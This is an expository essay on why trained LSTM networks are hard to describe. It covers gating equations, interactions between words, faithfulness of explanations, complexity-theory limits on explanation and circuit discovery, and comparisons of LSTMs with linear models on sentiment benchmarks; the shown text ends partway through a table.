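# Interpreting LSTMs: why they resist description and what counts as an adequate explanation

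## What is an LSTM, and why is it called a black box?

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network for sequences, such as the words of a sentence, the samples of a sound recording or the daily readings of a river gauge. It reads the sequence one element at a time and carries a summary of what it has read from each step to the next. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the design in 1997, and in the years before 2017 it was a standard tool for translating, transcribing and classifying language. Researchers often call LSTMs black boxes because a trained LSTM may correctly label a film review as hostile while nobody can say how it combined the words to reach that label.

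### How an LSTM works

The LSTM is one member of a wider family, the recurrent neural networks (RNNs). These networks take in each word as a vector, a list of numbers. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give the update of the simplest recurrent network as

$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for the word at step $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state, a vector carried over from the previous step. $U$ and $W$ are tables of weights learned in training, and $g$ is a function such as tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The network uses the same weights at every step. In principle, $h_t$ can hold information from the beginning of the text.

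In practice, a simple recurrent network mostly holds recent information. Jurafsky and Martin use the sentence "The flights the airline was canceling were full". To predict "were", a network has to retain the plural "flights" while it processes the singular "airline". Simple recurrent networks learn this badly, partly because training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and every step multiplies the signal by some factor. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, calculated how large that factor is. With the logistic sigmoid, a squashing function whose slope never exceeds 0.25, the signal tends to vanish as long as the weights stay below 4 in absolute size, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If almost no error signal gets back to "flights", the network cannot learn to retain it.

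Their remedy was a unit that keeps its value. It feeds back into itself with a weight of exactly 1, so the error signal passes through it unchanged. Such a unit is hard to train on its own, because the same incoming weight has to let useful inputs in at some moments and keep useless ones out at others. The outgoing weight has a similar conflict. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added gates. A gate is a vector of values between 0 and 1 that multiplies another signal to set how much of it passes. With an input gate and an output gate, their network learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps.

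The forget gate, which lets the network clear its memory, came later. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard design with eight variants, each with a single change, over 5,400 experimental runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant was significantly better than the standard design, and the forget gate was one of its two most critical parts.

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) gives the standard version as follows. The symbol $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each $W$, $V$ and $b$ holds learned weights. Both carried vectors start at zero.

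- Forget gate: $f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$. It sets how much of the old store survives this step.
- Input gate: $i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$. It sets how much new material enters the store.
- Candidate value: $g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$. This is the new material itself.
- Cell state: $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$. This is the store, made of what survives of the old plus what enters of the new.
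- Output gate: $o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$. It sets how much of the store the rest of the network receives now.
- Hidden state: $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$. This is what the LSTM passes on, both to the next step and to whatever comes after it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in a single entry of these vectors the store is 2, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is −0.8. The new store is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 1.4. If the output gate is 0.5, the hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(1.4), or about 0.44.

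After the last word, at step $T$, a final layer computes a score $z_j = W_j h_T$ for each of $C$ classes, for instance "positive" and "negative", where $W_j$ holds the learned weights for class $j$. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_C}}$$

This function, the softmax, rescales the scores so that they are all positive and add up to 1.

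*Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) introduced the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM with two gates and no separate cell state.

Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, have overtaken LSTMs in large-scale language work. But Jurafsky and Martin still describe the LSTM in 2026 as the standard unit for modern systems that use recurrent networks, and Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, listed flood warning and the magnetic control of nuclear fusion among its current uses. Their xLSTM builds directly on the LSTM. It keeps the gated cell state and adds exponential gates that make it easier to revise a stored value. One of its two forms also stores a matrix where the LSTM stores single numbers, and removes the hidden connections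 between time steps so that training can run in parallel. *Benchmarking Transformer and xLSTM for Time-Series Forecasting of Heat Consumption* (2026) is a recent application of xLSTM.

### The comparison with a linear model

The complaint that LSTMs are black boxes usually comes with a comparison. A linear model adds up one fixed contribution per input. For film reviews, a logistic regression can count how often each word occurs, multiply each count $n_k$ by that word's coefficient $w_k$, and add everything up:

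$$s = b + w_1 n_1 + w_2 n_2 + \dots$$

A final squashing function turns $s$ into a probability. The coefficient of "favorite" is the same in every review, so sorting the vocabulary by coefficient shows which words move the prediction toward a positive review. Duede (2022) writes in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that the dependence between the elements of a simple linear regression "can be read off directly". Murdoch and colleagues report that people generally treat logistic regression coefficients as a gold standard for interpretability, provided the model predicts well enough.

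Linear models are a slightly weaker standard of interpretability than they seem. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity. A linear model with a huge number of inputs may also be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Still, a coefficient shows how one input contributes to one model's score, given all the other inputs, which is far more than a single LSTM weight shows.

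A linear model on word counts leaves out interactions between words. An interaction is the part of the joint effect of several inputs that is not the sum of their separate effects. Suppose "not" alone moves a score by −0.5, "bad" alone by −2, and "not bad" by +1. The separate effects sum to −2.5, so the interaction is +3.5. Murdoch and colleagues give the example "used to be my favorite". The phrase is negative, but the coefficient for "favorite" is in the 93rd percentile in their logistic regression, and the model adds the same positive amount for the word here as in any other phrase.

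An LSTM can do better because it multiplies two factors, $i_t \odot g_t$, that each depend on both the current word and the words before it. The product therefore contains terms that depend on the current and earlier words together. The last layer of an LSTM is a logistic regression, so one can read off exactly how much each entry of $h_T$ adds to each class's score. This helps little, because the inputs to that regression are entries of a learned vector rather than words with known meanings.

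To relate a prediction back to the input words, researchers compute attributions. An attribution is a score for how much an input, or a group of inputs, contributed to one prediction. In the linear model, it is the coefficient times the count. For an LSTM, researchers have to invent a procedure for computing it, and that involves choices. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) pass the output score backwards through the network and divide it among the inputs. Where a gate multiplies a signal, there is no obvious way to split the credit between the two. They consider a rule that gives all of it to the signal, reasoning that gates control the flow of information and are not information themselves. That choice is reasonable, but the LSTM's equations do not require it.

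### The black-box argument

Murdoch and colleagues open their abstract with two sentences that many people in the field would sign. Laid out as an argument, they come to this:

1. LSTMs perform well because they learn complex, non-linear relationships.
2. We cannot describe these relationships.
3. Therefore LSTMs are black boxes.

According to the abstract of *Beyond Word Importance*, our inability to describe the relationships LSTMs learn "has led to LSTMs being characterized as black boxes". This describes how people talk about LSTMs and why. The introduction extends the point to deep learning in general, attributing its gains in accuracy over linear models to interactions that nobody can describe.

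The conclusion seems to need only the premise about description, but I think the premise about performance determines how much the missing description matters. If an LSTM got nearly all its accuracy from adding up the effects of individual words, people could describe that part and ignore the rest. But if the accuracy depends on interactions between words, nobody can describe the part that makes the model worth using. We would have to measure which is true, and the answer may differ from task to task.

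Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for two things: a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and a function that its owner keeps secret. COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box because it is proprietary. Rudin puts deep learning models in the "too complicated" group because they are highly recursive.

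Researchers can inspect every weight of an LSTM on their own computer, so the problem is not secrecy. The network that Murdoch and colleagues trained on film reviews has word vectors of length 300 and a hidden state of length 168. By the equations above, its gates and candidate value use 4 × (300 × 168 + 168 × 168 + 168) = 315,168 weights. Duede describes this situation as fully transparent mathematically, but with a logic that is "largely semantically unintelligible". The weights are known exactly, but nobody can translate them into statements about reviews.

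Lipton's strictest notion of transparency requires that a person could step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. For a review of 20 words, this small LSTM performs more than six million multiplications with its weights. A person doing one per second without stopping would need over ten weeks. They would end up with the same probability that the computer gave, and probably no better idea of where it came from.

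A person can therefore know all of an LSTM's weights and still lack a description of what it does. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) makes this point with the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the elements the person could cite to explain what the system does, so they differ between people. An engineer who wants to repair a loan-scoring system needs to know the internal variables that turn inputs into outputs, while a bank teller needs to know what to type in and which output to pass on. Networks also learn abstract representations that do not correspond neatly to single weights, and these may explain more than the weights do. Below, "black box" means a model whose parts anyone can inspect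 but whose learned relationships nobody can state in usable terms.

### What "cannot describe" might mean

An LSTM's equations and weights describe it completely, so in one sense the claim that LSTMs cannot be described is plainly false. The claim is only interesting if "describe" means something like "state in a form short and familiar enough for a person to use". Even then, "cannot" is ambiguous between at least three claims of very different strength.

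It may mean "have not yet", which is a claim about the state of research at some date. One good description of a model would make it false for that model. Murdoch and colleagues presumably meant something close to this, since their next sentence offers a method for describing the relationships, contextual decomposition, which scores phrases as well as words.

Calling an LSTM a black box may mean that people cannot understand it with reasonable effort. Humphreys has a stronger notion, essential opacity, for systems whose relevant elements are impossible for a person to know. Zednik takes "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power. On that reading, better tools make fewer systems essentially opaque, though some may stay opaque even with the best tools.

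"Black box" may also mean that we cannot understand the network even in principle. Humphreys's wording, quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), allows this reading because it refers to what is impossible "given the nature of" the knower. The same paper cites Alvarado and Humphreys, who asked in 2017 whether some network representations are permanently unknowable because their features correspond to no familiar concept in language. It is hard to see how failed attempts at description could settle this question, since we would also expect failures if the right method had not yet been found.

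Duede reports the philosopher Creel's argument that we cannot know which algorithm a deep network implements, precisely because the network developed it on its own during training. This argument does not work as it stands. Nobody knows the algorithm at the outset because nobody wrote it, but people may still be able to find it out. Physiologists worked out how the heart pumps blood even though nobody designed it. An argument that we cannot know the algorithm even in principle would have to show something about the relationships the network learned, for example that every accurate statement of them is too long for a human mind to hold.

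### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns against confusing two ways an explanation can be good. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. The paper gives the example of a second program that learns from human-written explanations to produce a paragraph of reasons for each prediction. The paragraphs may read well, but nothing guarantees that they have any connection with what the model computed. If a judge relies on such a paragraph when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

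An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be unfaithful to how the model works. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the first model's predictions. Treating the second model as an explanation would wrongly suggest that the first one uses race.

People cannot check whether an explanation is faithful by asking whether it makes sense because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This matters for the black-box argument, since only a faithful description counts against the claim that we cannot describe what LSTMs learn. But any explanation simpler than the model loses some information and will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness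 as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful in practice for a given model, task or kind of input.

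## Why are non-linear relationships hard to describe?

A list of numbers, one per input, fully describes a linear model but not a non-linear one. How much longer a correct description of a non-linear model has to be depends on how many combinations of words matter, how the gates respond to context, how often the network repeats its update, and how it spreads information over its units. These factors are easier to distinguish in a network small enough to work out by hand.

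### A two-unit network that reads "not bad"

In a simple example, two memory units receive the words "good", with the value +1, and "bad", with the value −1. The first unit's candidate value is the tanh of the word's value, which is 0.762 for "good" and −0.762 for "bad". The second unit's candidate value is the negative of the first's. The first unit's input gate is normally 0.9 and the second unit's is 0.1, but right after the word "not" these two values swap.

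The ordinary gate equation can produce this swap. With a bias of +2.2, the logistic sigmoid gives 0.9. If another entry of the hidden state is 1 after "not" and 0 otherwise, a weight of −4.4 on that entry lowers the gate to 0.1 after "not". The second unit uses the same numbers with opposite signs. We leave out the output gate and the final tanh, and take the output to be the sum of the two stores.

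| Phrase | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.69 | −0.08 | +0.61 |
| bad | −0.69 | 0.08 | −0.61 |
| not good | 0.08 | −0.69 | −0.61 |
| not bad | −0.08 | 0.69 | +0.61 |

One way to describe the network is to give each word a fixed contribution. If the four phrases are equally common, "good", "bad" and "not" each appear with +0.61 as often as with −0.61, so the squared error is smallest when every word's contribution is zero. The description then predicts 0 for all four phrases, and the whole effect comes from interaction between the words.

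The result depends on the texts as well as the network. If "not" preceded only one adjective in ten, the best fixed contribution of "good" would be 0.9 × 0.61 − 0.1 × 0.61, or about +0.49, which would have the correct sign nine times out of ten.

The network is easy to describe in one short, exact sentence: "not" reverses the sign of the next word. Yet a description that uses fixed contributions fails completely on the four phrases.

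### How many interactions a review could contain

Real reviews contain many more combinations of words. Murdoch and colleagues found phrases such as "not worth the time" in Yelp reviews, and they tested their method only on texts of at most 40 words to save computation. A 40-word text contains 780 pairs of words and 820 unbroken phrases, counting single words as phrases. It has 2⁴⁰ subsets of words, or about 1.1 trillion, and each subset of two or more words could in principle have its own interaction. The average review in the Yelp data has about 160 words and therefore roughly 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ subsets.

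A computer could run the small film-review LSTM described earlier on every subset of the words in a 40-word review. Each run takes about 12.6 million multiplications with the weights, so a chip that performs a hundred trillion multiplications per second would need about 38 hours. The resulting table would have 1.1 trillion outputs for a single review, too many for anyone to read.

The number of subsets exaggerates the difficulty in one respect. An LSTM with some 315,000 weights cannot give 1.1 trillion subsets independent effects, because it computes all the effects from the same weights. The LSTM itself is therefore a much shorter description of its interactions than a table listing every subset's effect, but a person needs a description that is much shorter still.

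One popular way to shrink the table is to compute a Shapley value for each word. It averages how much the output changes when the word joins each possible subset of the others. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, give the formula

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

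Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ words and $v(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present. For "not bad" in the two-unit network, "bad" changes the output by −0.61 when it is added first and by +0.61 when it is added to "not", so its score, the average of the two, is 0. "Not" changes nothing when it is added first and adds 1.22 when it is added to "bad", so its score is +0.61. In "not good", the score of "not" is −0.61. The scores in each phrase add up to the phrase's output, but a reader would not guess the reversal rule from either phrase alone. For a 40-word text, the exact score of each word is an average over about 550 billion subsets.

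### Context-dependent gates and repeated steps

The two-unit network has one switch with two settings. In a real LSTM every gate takes a continuous range of values, and the network applies its update again at each word. Substituting the equation for the cell state into itself gives

$$c_T = \sum_{s=1}^{T} f_T \odot f_{T-1} \odot \dots \odot f_{s+1} \odot i_s \odot g_s$$

This has one term per word, like a linear model, but each word's coefficient is in effect a function of the entire text. The value written to the store at word $s$, $i_s \odot g_s$, depends on the words before it. Every later forget gate then multiplies that value, and those gates depend on the later words too.

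Small differences between gate values compound over many steps. Information from the first word of a 40-word review passes through 39 forget gates. If each gate is 0.99, about 68% of that information remains at the end, but if each is 0.9, less than 2% does. In some recurrent networks, the repeated update also magnifies tiny differences in the starting state.

Repetition does not always make a description long, though. A network that multiplies a stored sign by −1 whenever it reads a 1 records whether the number of 1s was odd or even. After 40 steps the result depends on all 40 inputs jointly, but describing it takes no more words than after two steps.

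### Information spread over many units

The two-unit network stores the sentiment of the phrase in the sum of its units, not in either unit alone. The difference between the units stores the value of the adjective regardless of "not". It is +0.76 after "good" and "not good", and −0.76 after "bad" and "not bad". A researcher who inspected the units one by one would instead see that the first responds mostly to plain adjectives and the second mostly to negated ones.

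Both descriptions are correct. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should not assume a network has a single true decomposition into parts, because the useful one depends on whether they want to predict the model, control it or understand how it generalises. It also reports that individual neurons often don't correspond to meaningful roles, and that many researchers now suspect networks encode features as overlapping directions across many neurons. A researcher can easily stumble on the sum and difference of two units, but with 168 units there are endlessly many weighted sums to try, and the network may use codes that no weighted sum recovers.

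This quickly becomes a problem, even in small trained networks. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks. Some are simple recurrent networks, without gates, trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Their units apply the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so each network is exactly linear within each of many regions of its input space.

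For ARC, an explanation is a way to work out the network's accuracy from its weights, without simply running it on examples. For full understanding, the explanation must also leave no more unexplained coincidences, measured in bits, than training put into the weights. The smallest network has two units and ten weights, and takes two numbers as input. ARC checked the network's six linear regions one by one and predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation contains about 40 bits of unexplained coincidence, more than half of which come from two coefficients that agree to within about one part in 2,000 in two of the regions.

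The next network, with four units and 32 weights, was too large to explain purely region by region, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC used approximate symmetries to shorten the work and considers the network more or less understood.

The third network has 16 units and 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Two of its units keep track of the largest number so far. One holds the maximum up to the previous step, and the other holds how much the latest number raised it. A third unit holds how far the latest number falls short of the maximum. Two more make the same comparison with a maximum that leaves out one of the earlier numbers. This is useful because when the largest number is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. Most of the remaining 11 units have dense connections, and ARC could not use what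 it knew to estimate the accuracy well. Outside researchers have since worked out roughly what several more units do.

This network's task takes one sentence to state, and ARC built a 22-unit network by hand that does it with 99% accuracy. "It finds the second-largest number" describes the task, but as a description of the trained network it is wrong for about one input in 21, and it doesn't identify which ones. A faithful description also has to cover the errors, which may follow no rule that anyone would think to look for.

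### What complexity theory proves

The difficulties so far might just reflect a lack of good tools. Complexity theory can rule out some tools in advance by proving how the computation needed to answer a question grows with the size of the model. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared three kinds of model that take yes/no inputs and give a yes/no output. Their linear model adds weighted inputs and outputs yes if the sum reaches a threshold. Their neural networks are feedforward, meaning they process the input in a fixed series of layers without a loop.

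| Question about a prediction | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* inputs change the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Are some *k* of the inputs enough to fix the output? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Are these particular inputs enough to fix the output? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
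| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give a yes? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which computer scientists treat as manageable. The other entries are classes of problems that nobody knows how to solve in polynomial time, and most researchers believe no polynomial method exists. The class Σ₂ᵖ is probably harder than NP, and #P, which is about counting solutions, is probably harder still.

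The proofs show where the difficulty comes from. To find the smallest change that flips a linear classifier's output, we can rank the inputs by how strongly each supports that output and change them in order, strongest first. A neural network has no such ranking, because the importance of each input depends on the others. ReLU units can also imitate AND, OR and NOT, so a network can encode any logical formula, and answering a question about the network can require solving a hard logic problem.

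On the last question, linear classifiers are in the same complexity class as neural networks. Counting the ways to reach a threshold amounts to counting the sets of items that fit in a knapsack with a weight limit, a known hard problem. Barceló and colleagues also prove that a fast method can approximate the count as closely as one likes for linear classifiers, but that under standard assumptions no such method exists for neural networks. Even so, linear models are not always easier to answer questions about than non-linear ones, since decision trees are non-linear and the exact count is easy to compute for them.

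Results for Shapley values support the same conclusion. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues prove that computing them exactly is NP-hard for recurrent networks with ReLU units that output a class, even when the inputs are statistically independent. But they give a polynomial-time method for weighted automata, which read a sequence by multiplying together one matrix per symbol and output a number. The method works for two of the three common ways of treating missing inputs. Multiplying the matrices creates many interactions between distant symbols, so weighted automata are highly non-linear in their inputs.

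The two-unit network can take this form if its stores accumulate over a longer text. It only has to carry a sign and a running total. "Not" sets the sign to −1, and an adjective adds ±0.61 times the sign to the total, then resets the sign to +1. Each step is a matrix multiplication on the sign, the total and a constant 1. So a fast exact method exists even for the example in which every fixed contribution was zero.

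The difficulty also depends on what the model outputs. For ensembles of decision trees, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues find that exact Shapley values are easy to compute when the ensemble outputs a number and hard when it outputs a class. Combining linear models can also make them hard to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs is harder for a vote among a fixed number of linear models than for a vote among the same number of decision trees.

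The evidence is mixed on whether the number of steps is the main reason explanations are hard to compute. Barceló and colleagues find, under a finer analysis, that the smallest-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with six. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) studies networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Computing exact Shapley values for these networks remains hard when the depth is constant, but takes polynomial time when the width is fixed. This is plausibly because a narrow layer has few possible states, so a program can keep track of them all. An unrolled LSTM has one layer per word, and each layer is as wide as the LSTM's state. By analogy, the number of units would be a bigger obstacle than the length of the text, although real LSTMs do not have two-valued units.

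Researchers who look inside the network face similar limits. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) show that finding the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of units that reproduces the network's output without the rest, is NP-hard. This holds even when researchers can see every weight and experiment on every unit. The proof converts a map of who knows whom into a four-layer network, which contains a circuit of 17 units exactly when the map contains five people who all know one another. The circuit has one unit for each person, one for each of the ten pairs, and two more. A fast method that always found the smallest circuit could therefore also be used to determine quickly whether any such map contains a group of a given size who all know one another.

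Their follow-up, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), extends this result to many kinds of circuit. Accepting an approximately smallest circuit does not make the search feasible, and neither does keeping the network shallow. It is feasible to find a circuit that reproduces the output for one input, together with one unit whose removal is known to break the circuit. However, such a circuit may contain many unnecessary units and may fail on other inputs.

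### What worst-case results leave open

An NP-hardness result means that, if the usual conjectures hold, no method is fast on every network of a given kind. It doesn't directly establish how hard any one trained LSTM is to analyze. A sentiment model isn't trained to encode a map of acquaintances, and training may produce networks with a regular structure that makes the questions easy. Programs that solve logical puzzles often handle large practical cases well, although the general problem is NP-complete, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that several of their circuit questions translate into such puzzles.

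They are still pessimistic about trained networks. They think the evidence so far counts against helpful structure, because current search methods often return circuits that are unfaithful, too large or inconsistent from task to task. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same methods would also fail on a network that had a short description of a kind they aren't designed to find. However, ARC's 432-weight network came from ordinary training, and it resisted description even though the team was free to use any method.

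A model can also have a short description and still be hard to answer questions about. The linear classifier in the table has a one-line formula, but counting its completions is #P-complete. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right notion of interpretability, and they note that its results depend on which questions one picks. The theorems also cover only feedforward networks and ReLU networks, not LSTMs. LSTMs are unlikely to be easier in the worst case, though, because their gates can come very close to 0 or 1 and so imitate logical operations.

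### Does non-linearity make a relationship indescribable?

A relationship can be non-linear and still be easy to describe, so non-linearity alone does not justify the black-box argument's step from "complex, non-linear relationships" to "we cannot describe them". "Exclusive or", for example, outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. That sentence describes the rule completely, but no sum of fixed contributions from the inputs reproduces it. The best such sum predicts ½ in all four cases. The two-unit network follows the same pattern, since its output is negative exactly when the input contains either "not" or "bad" but not both.

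Linear relationships can also be hard to take in. A linear model might have 100,000 features, such as the words and word pairs in a large collection of reviews. Reading its coefficients aloud at one per second would take almost 28 hours, and the listener would still hardly be able to say what the model does overall. This difficulty is milder, though, because explaining the score of one 40-word review takes only the coefficients of the features it contains. There are fewer than a hundred of these, and they mean the same in every review. Non-linear relationships don't have this limit on how much a person must look up, although some can still be described briefly.

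Context-dependent gates don't explain the difficulty either, because the reversal after "not" is such a gate and is easy to describe. Nor does repetition, since the odd-or-even network repeats the same step and is also easy to describe. Spreading information over several units makes a description harder to find, but doesn't necessarily make it longer. In the two-unit network, taking the right sum of the units removes the problem.

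Non-linear relationships are hard to describe when a trained network relies on many interactions that no short rule can generate. Suppose a network knows 2,000 adjectives. If "not" reverses each of them, one rule covers 2,000 interactions. If "not" has a different effect on each adjective, turning "bad" into faint praise and "terrible" into something still fairly negative, the description may need 2,000 separate entries, and perhaps another 2,000 for "not very". Both networks are equally non-linear, but only the second supports the black-box argument.

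## How much of an LSTM's performance comes from non-linear relationships?

One premise of the black-box argument is that LSTMs perform well because they learn complex, non-linear relationships. If so, a linear model should do clearly worse on the same task. Several groups have compared LSTMs with linear models at classifying reviews as positive or negative.

### LSTMs and linear models on reviews

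Most of these comparisons use one of three datasets. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews, with labels for each sentence and the phrases inside it. The IMDB dataset contains 50,000 film reviews, all strongly positive or strongly negative. The Yelp polarity dataset has 560,000 reviews for training and 38,000 for testing, where one or two stars means negative and four or five means positive. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built the Yelp dataset for *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*.

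Murdoch and colleagues used the Treebank and Yelp. Their LSTM misclassified 4.6% of the Yelp reviews, while a linear model misclassified 5.7%. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) covers the Treebank, Yelp and IMDB. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) covers Yelp and IMDB. The table gives the percentage of test reviews each model classified correctly.

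| Source | Dataset | What the linear model counts | Linear model | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murdoch and colleagues | Treebank | words | 83.2 | 87.2 |
| Murdoch and colleagues | Yelp | words and short phrases | 94.3 | 95.4 |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | Treebank | words | 79.74 | 80.09 |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | Yelp | words | 93.37 | 95.05 |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | IMDB | words | 88.53 | 86.93 |
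| Maheswaranathan and Sussillo | IMDB | words | 89.47 | 91.59 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yelp | words and short phrases | 95.64 | 94.74 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Amazon | words and short phrases | 92.02 | 93.90 |

The LSTM usually scores higher, but never by more than four points, and it scores lower twice. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much. A lead of 0.35 points on the Treebank would be about 40 sentences even if the test had covered the entire dataset. Training details seem to matter at least as much as model type, since the two Treebank LSTMs differ by seven points and the two IMDB LSTMs by almost five.

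The linear models that count phrases also capture interactions between words. A model with its own coefficient for "not bad" can give the phrase an effect that differs from the sum of the effects of "not" and "bad". When Zhang and colleagues counted only the 50,000 most frequent words, their linear model got 7.76% of Yelp reviews wrong, or 6.34% with a better weighting of the counts. Counting the 500,000 most frequent sequences of up to five words reduced the error to 4.36%. So interactions improve accuracy on Yelp, but many of the useful ones occur in short, common phrases, and anyone can look up their coefficients.

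Linear models do not capture all the useful information in the reviews. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (2016) reports an error rate of 2.90% on Yelp for a convolutional network, a non-linear model that scans a text in short windows. The network made a third fewer errors than the best linear model.

### Shuffling the words

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested more directly how much a trained network relies on word order. Their main network was a GRU, a simpler variant of the LSTM, which classified 95.84% of Yelp reviews correctly. When they shuffled the words of each test review, the same network's accuracy fell by about four points, to roughly the level of a linear model that counts words. Their LSTM's accuracy fell by a similar amount, while the accuracy of a simple recurrent network without gates barely changed.

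The four-point drop is only a rough measure of what interactions contribute. It may overstate their contribution, because shuffling can put "not" in front of a word it never modified, and the network wasn't trained on such scrambled text. But shuffling also leaves some interactions intact, and the drop doesn't capture those. If a tenth word of praise counts for less than the first, for example, that is still true after shuffling.

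The same paper shows that a fairly simple model can recover most of the benefit. It gives each word a fixed weight, as in a linear model, plus three extra weights that take effect after any of 400 modifier words, such as "not" or "extremely", and fade over the next few words. It also treats the beginning and end of a review as modifiers. This model reached 95.63% on Yelp, which is about 90% of the way from the word-counting model's 93.57% to the GRU's 95.84%. It is not a short description, since it would have about 360,000 weights with the GRU's vocabulary of 90,000 words. But each weight has a clear meaning, which is how much one word counts on its own or after a modifier. On this dataset, then, most of the accuracy gained from interactions between words comes from interactions that can be described.

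### Why a small gap can hide a large difference

Two models with similar accuracy may still classify many cases differently. Murdoch and colleagues trained an LSTM and a linear model on Yelp reviews. On the 38,000 test reviews, the LSTM made about 1,750 errors and the linear model made about 2,170. Given only these error counts, the models could have disagreed on anywhere from about 420 reviews, if the linear model made all of the LSTM's errors and some more, to about 3,900, if they had no errors in common.

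The disagreements may also be concentrated in one kind of review. Suppose the correct label for 50 of 1,000 reviews depends on a phrase like "used to be my favorite", and both models classify 930 of the other 950 correctly. If the LSTM gets 45 of the 50 right and the linear model gets 15, their accuracies are 97.5% and 94.5%. The gap is three points overall and 60 points on reviews of that kind.

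The two models may reach the same answer in different ways. An LSTM could use interactions in every review but gain from them in only a few, because word counts alone give the right answer in the rest. The gap in accuracy therefore shows how much non-linear relationships improve the score on a dataset, but not how many of the LSTM's decisions involve them, which a faithful description would have to cover.

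### Language modelling and other tasks that depend on order

Word-counting models fail at some tasks because they ignore word order. "The keys for the cabinet" takes the verb "are" and "the cabinet for the keys" takes "is", but the two phrases contain the same words. A model that adds up a fixed contribution from each word must therefore predict the same verb for both. The same problem arises throughout language modelling, the task of predicting the next word of a text.

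For this question, it is more useful to remove parts of the LSTM and see which ones it needs. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018) did this in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*. They first replaced the candidate value with a linear function of the current word, removing its dependence on the previous hidden state. In another version, they also made the gates depend only on the current word. Separately, they tried removing the gates, which leaves a simple recurrent network.

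| Version | Language modelling, medium network (perplexity) | Language modelling, large network (perplexity) | English–German translation (BLEU) | Parsing (% of words attached correctly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 83.9 | 78.8 | 38.19 | 90.60 |
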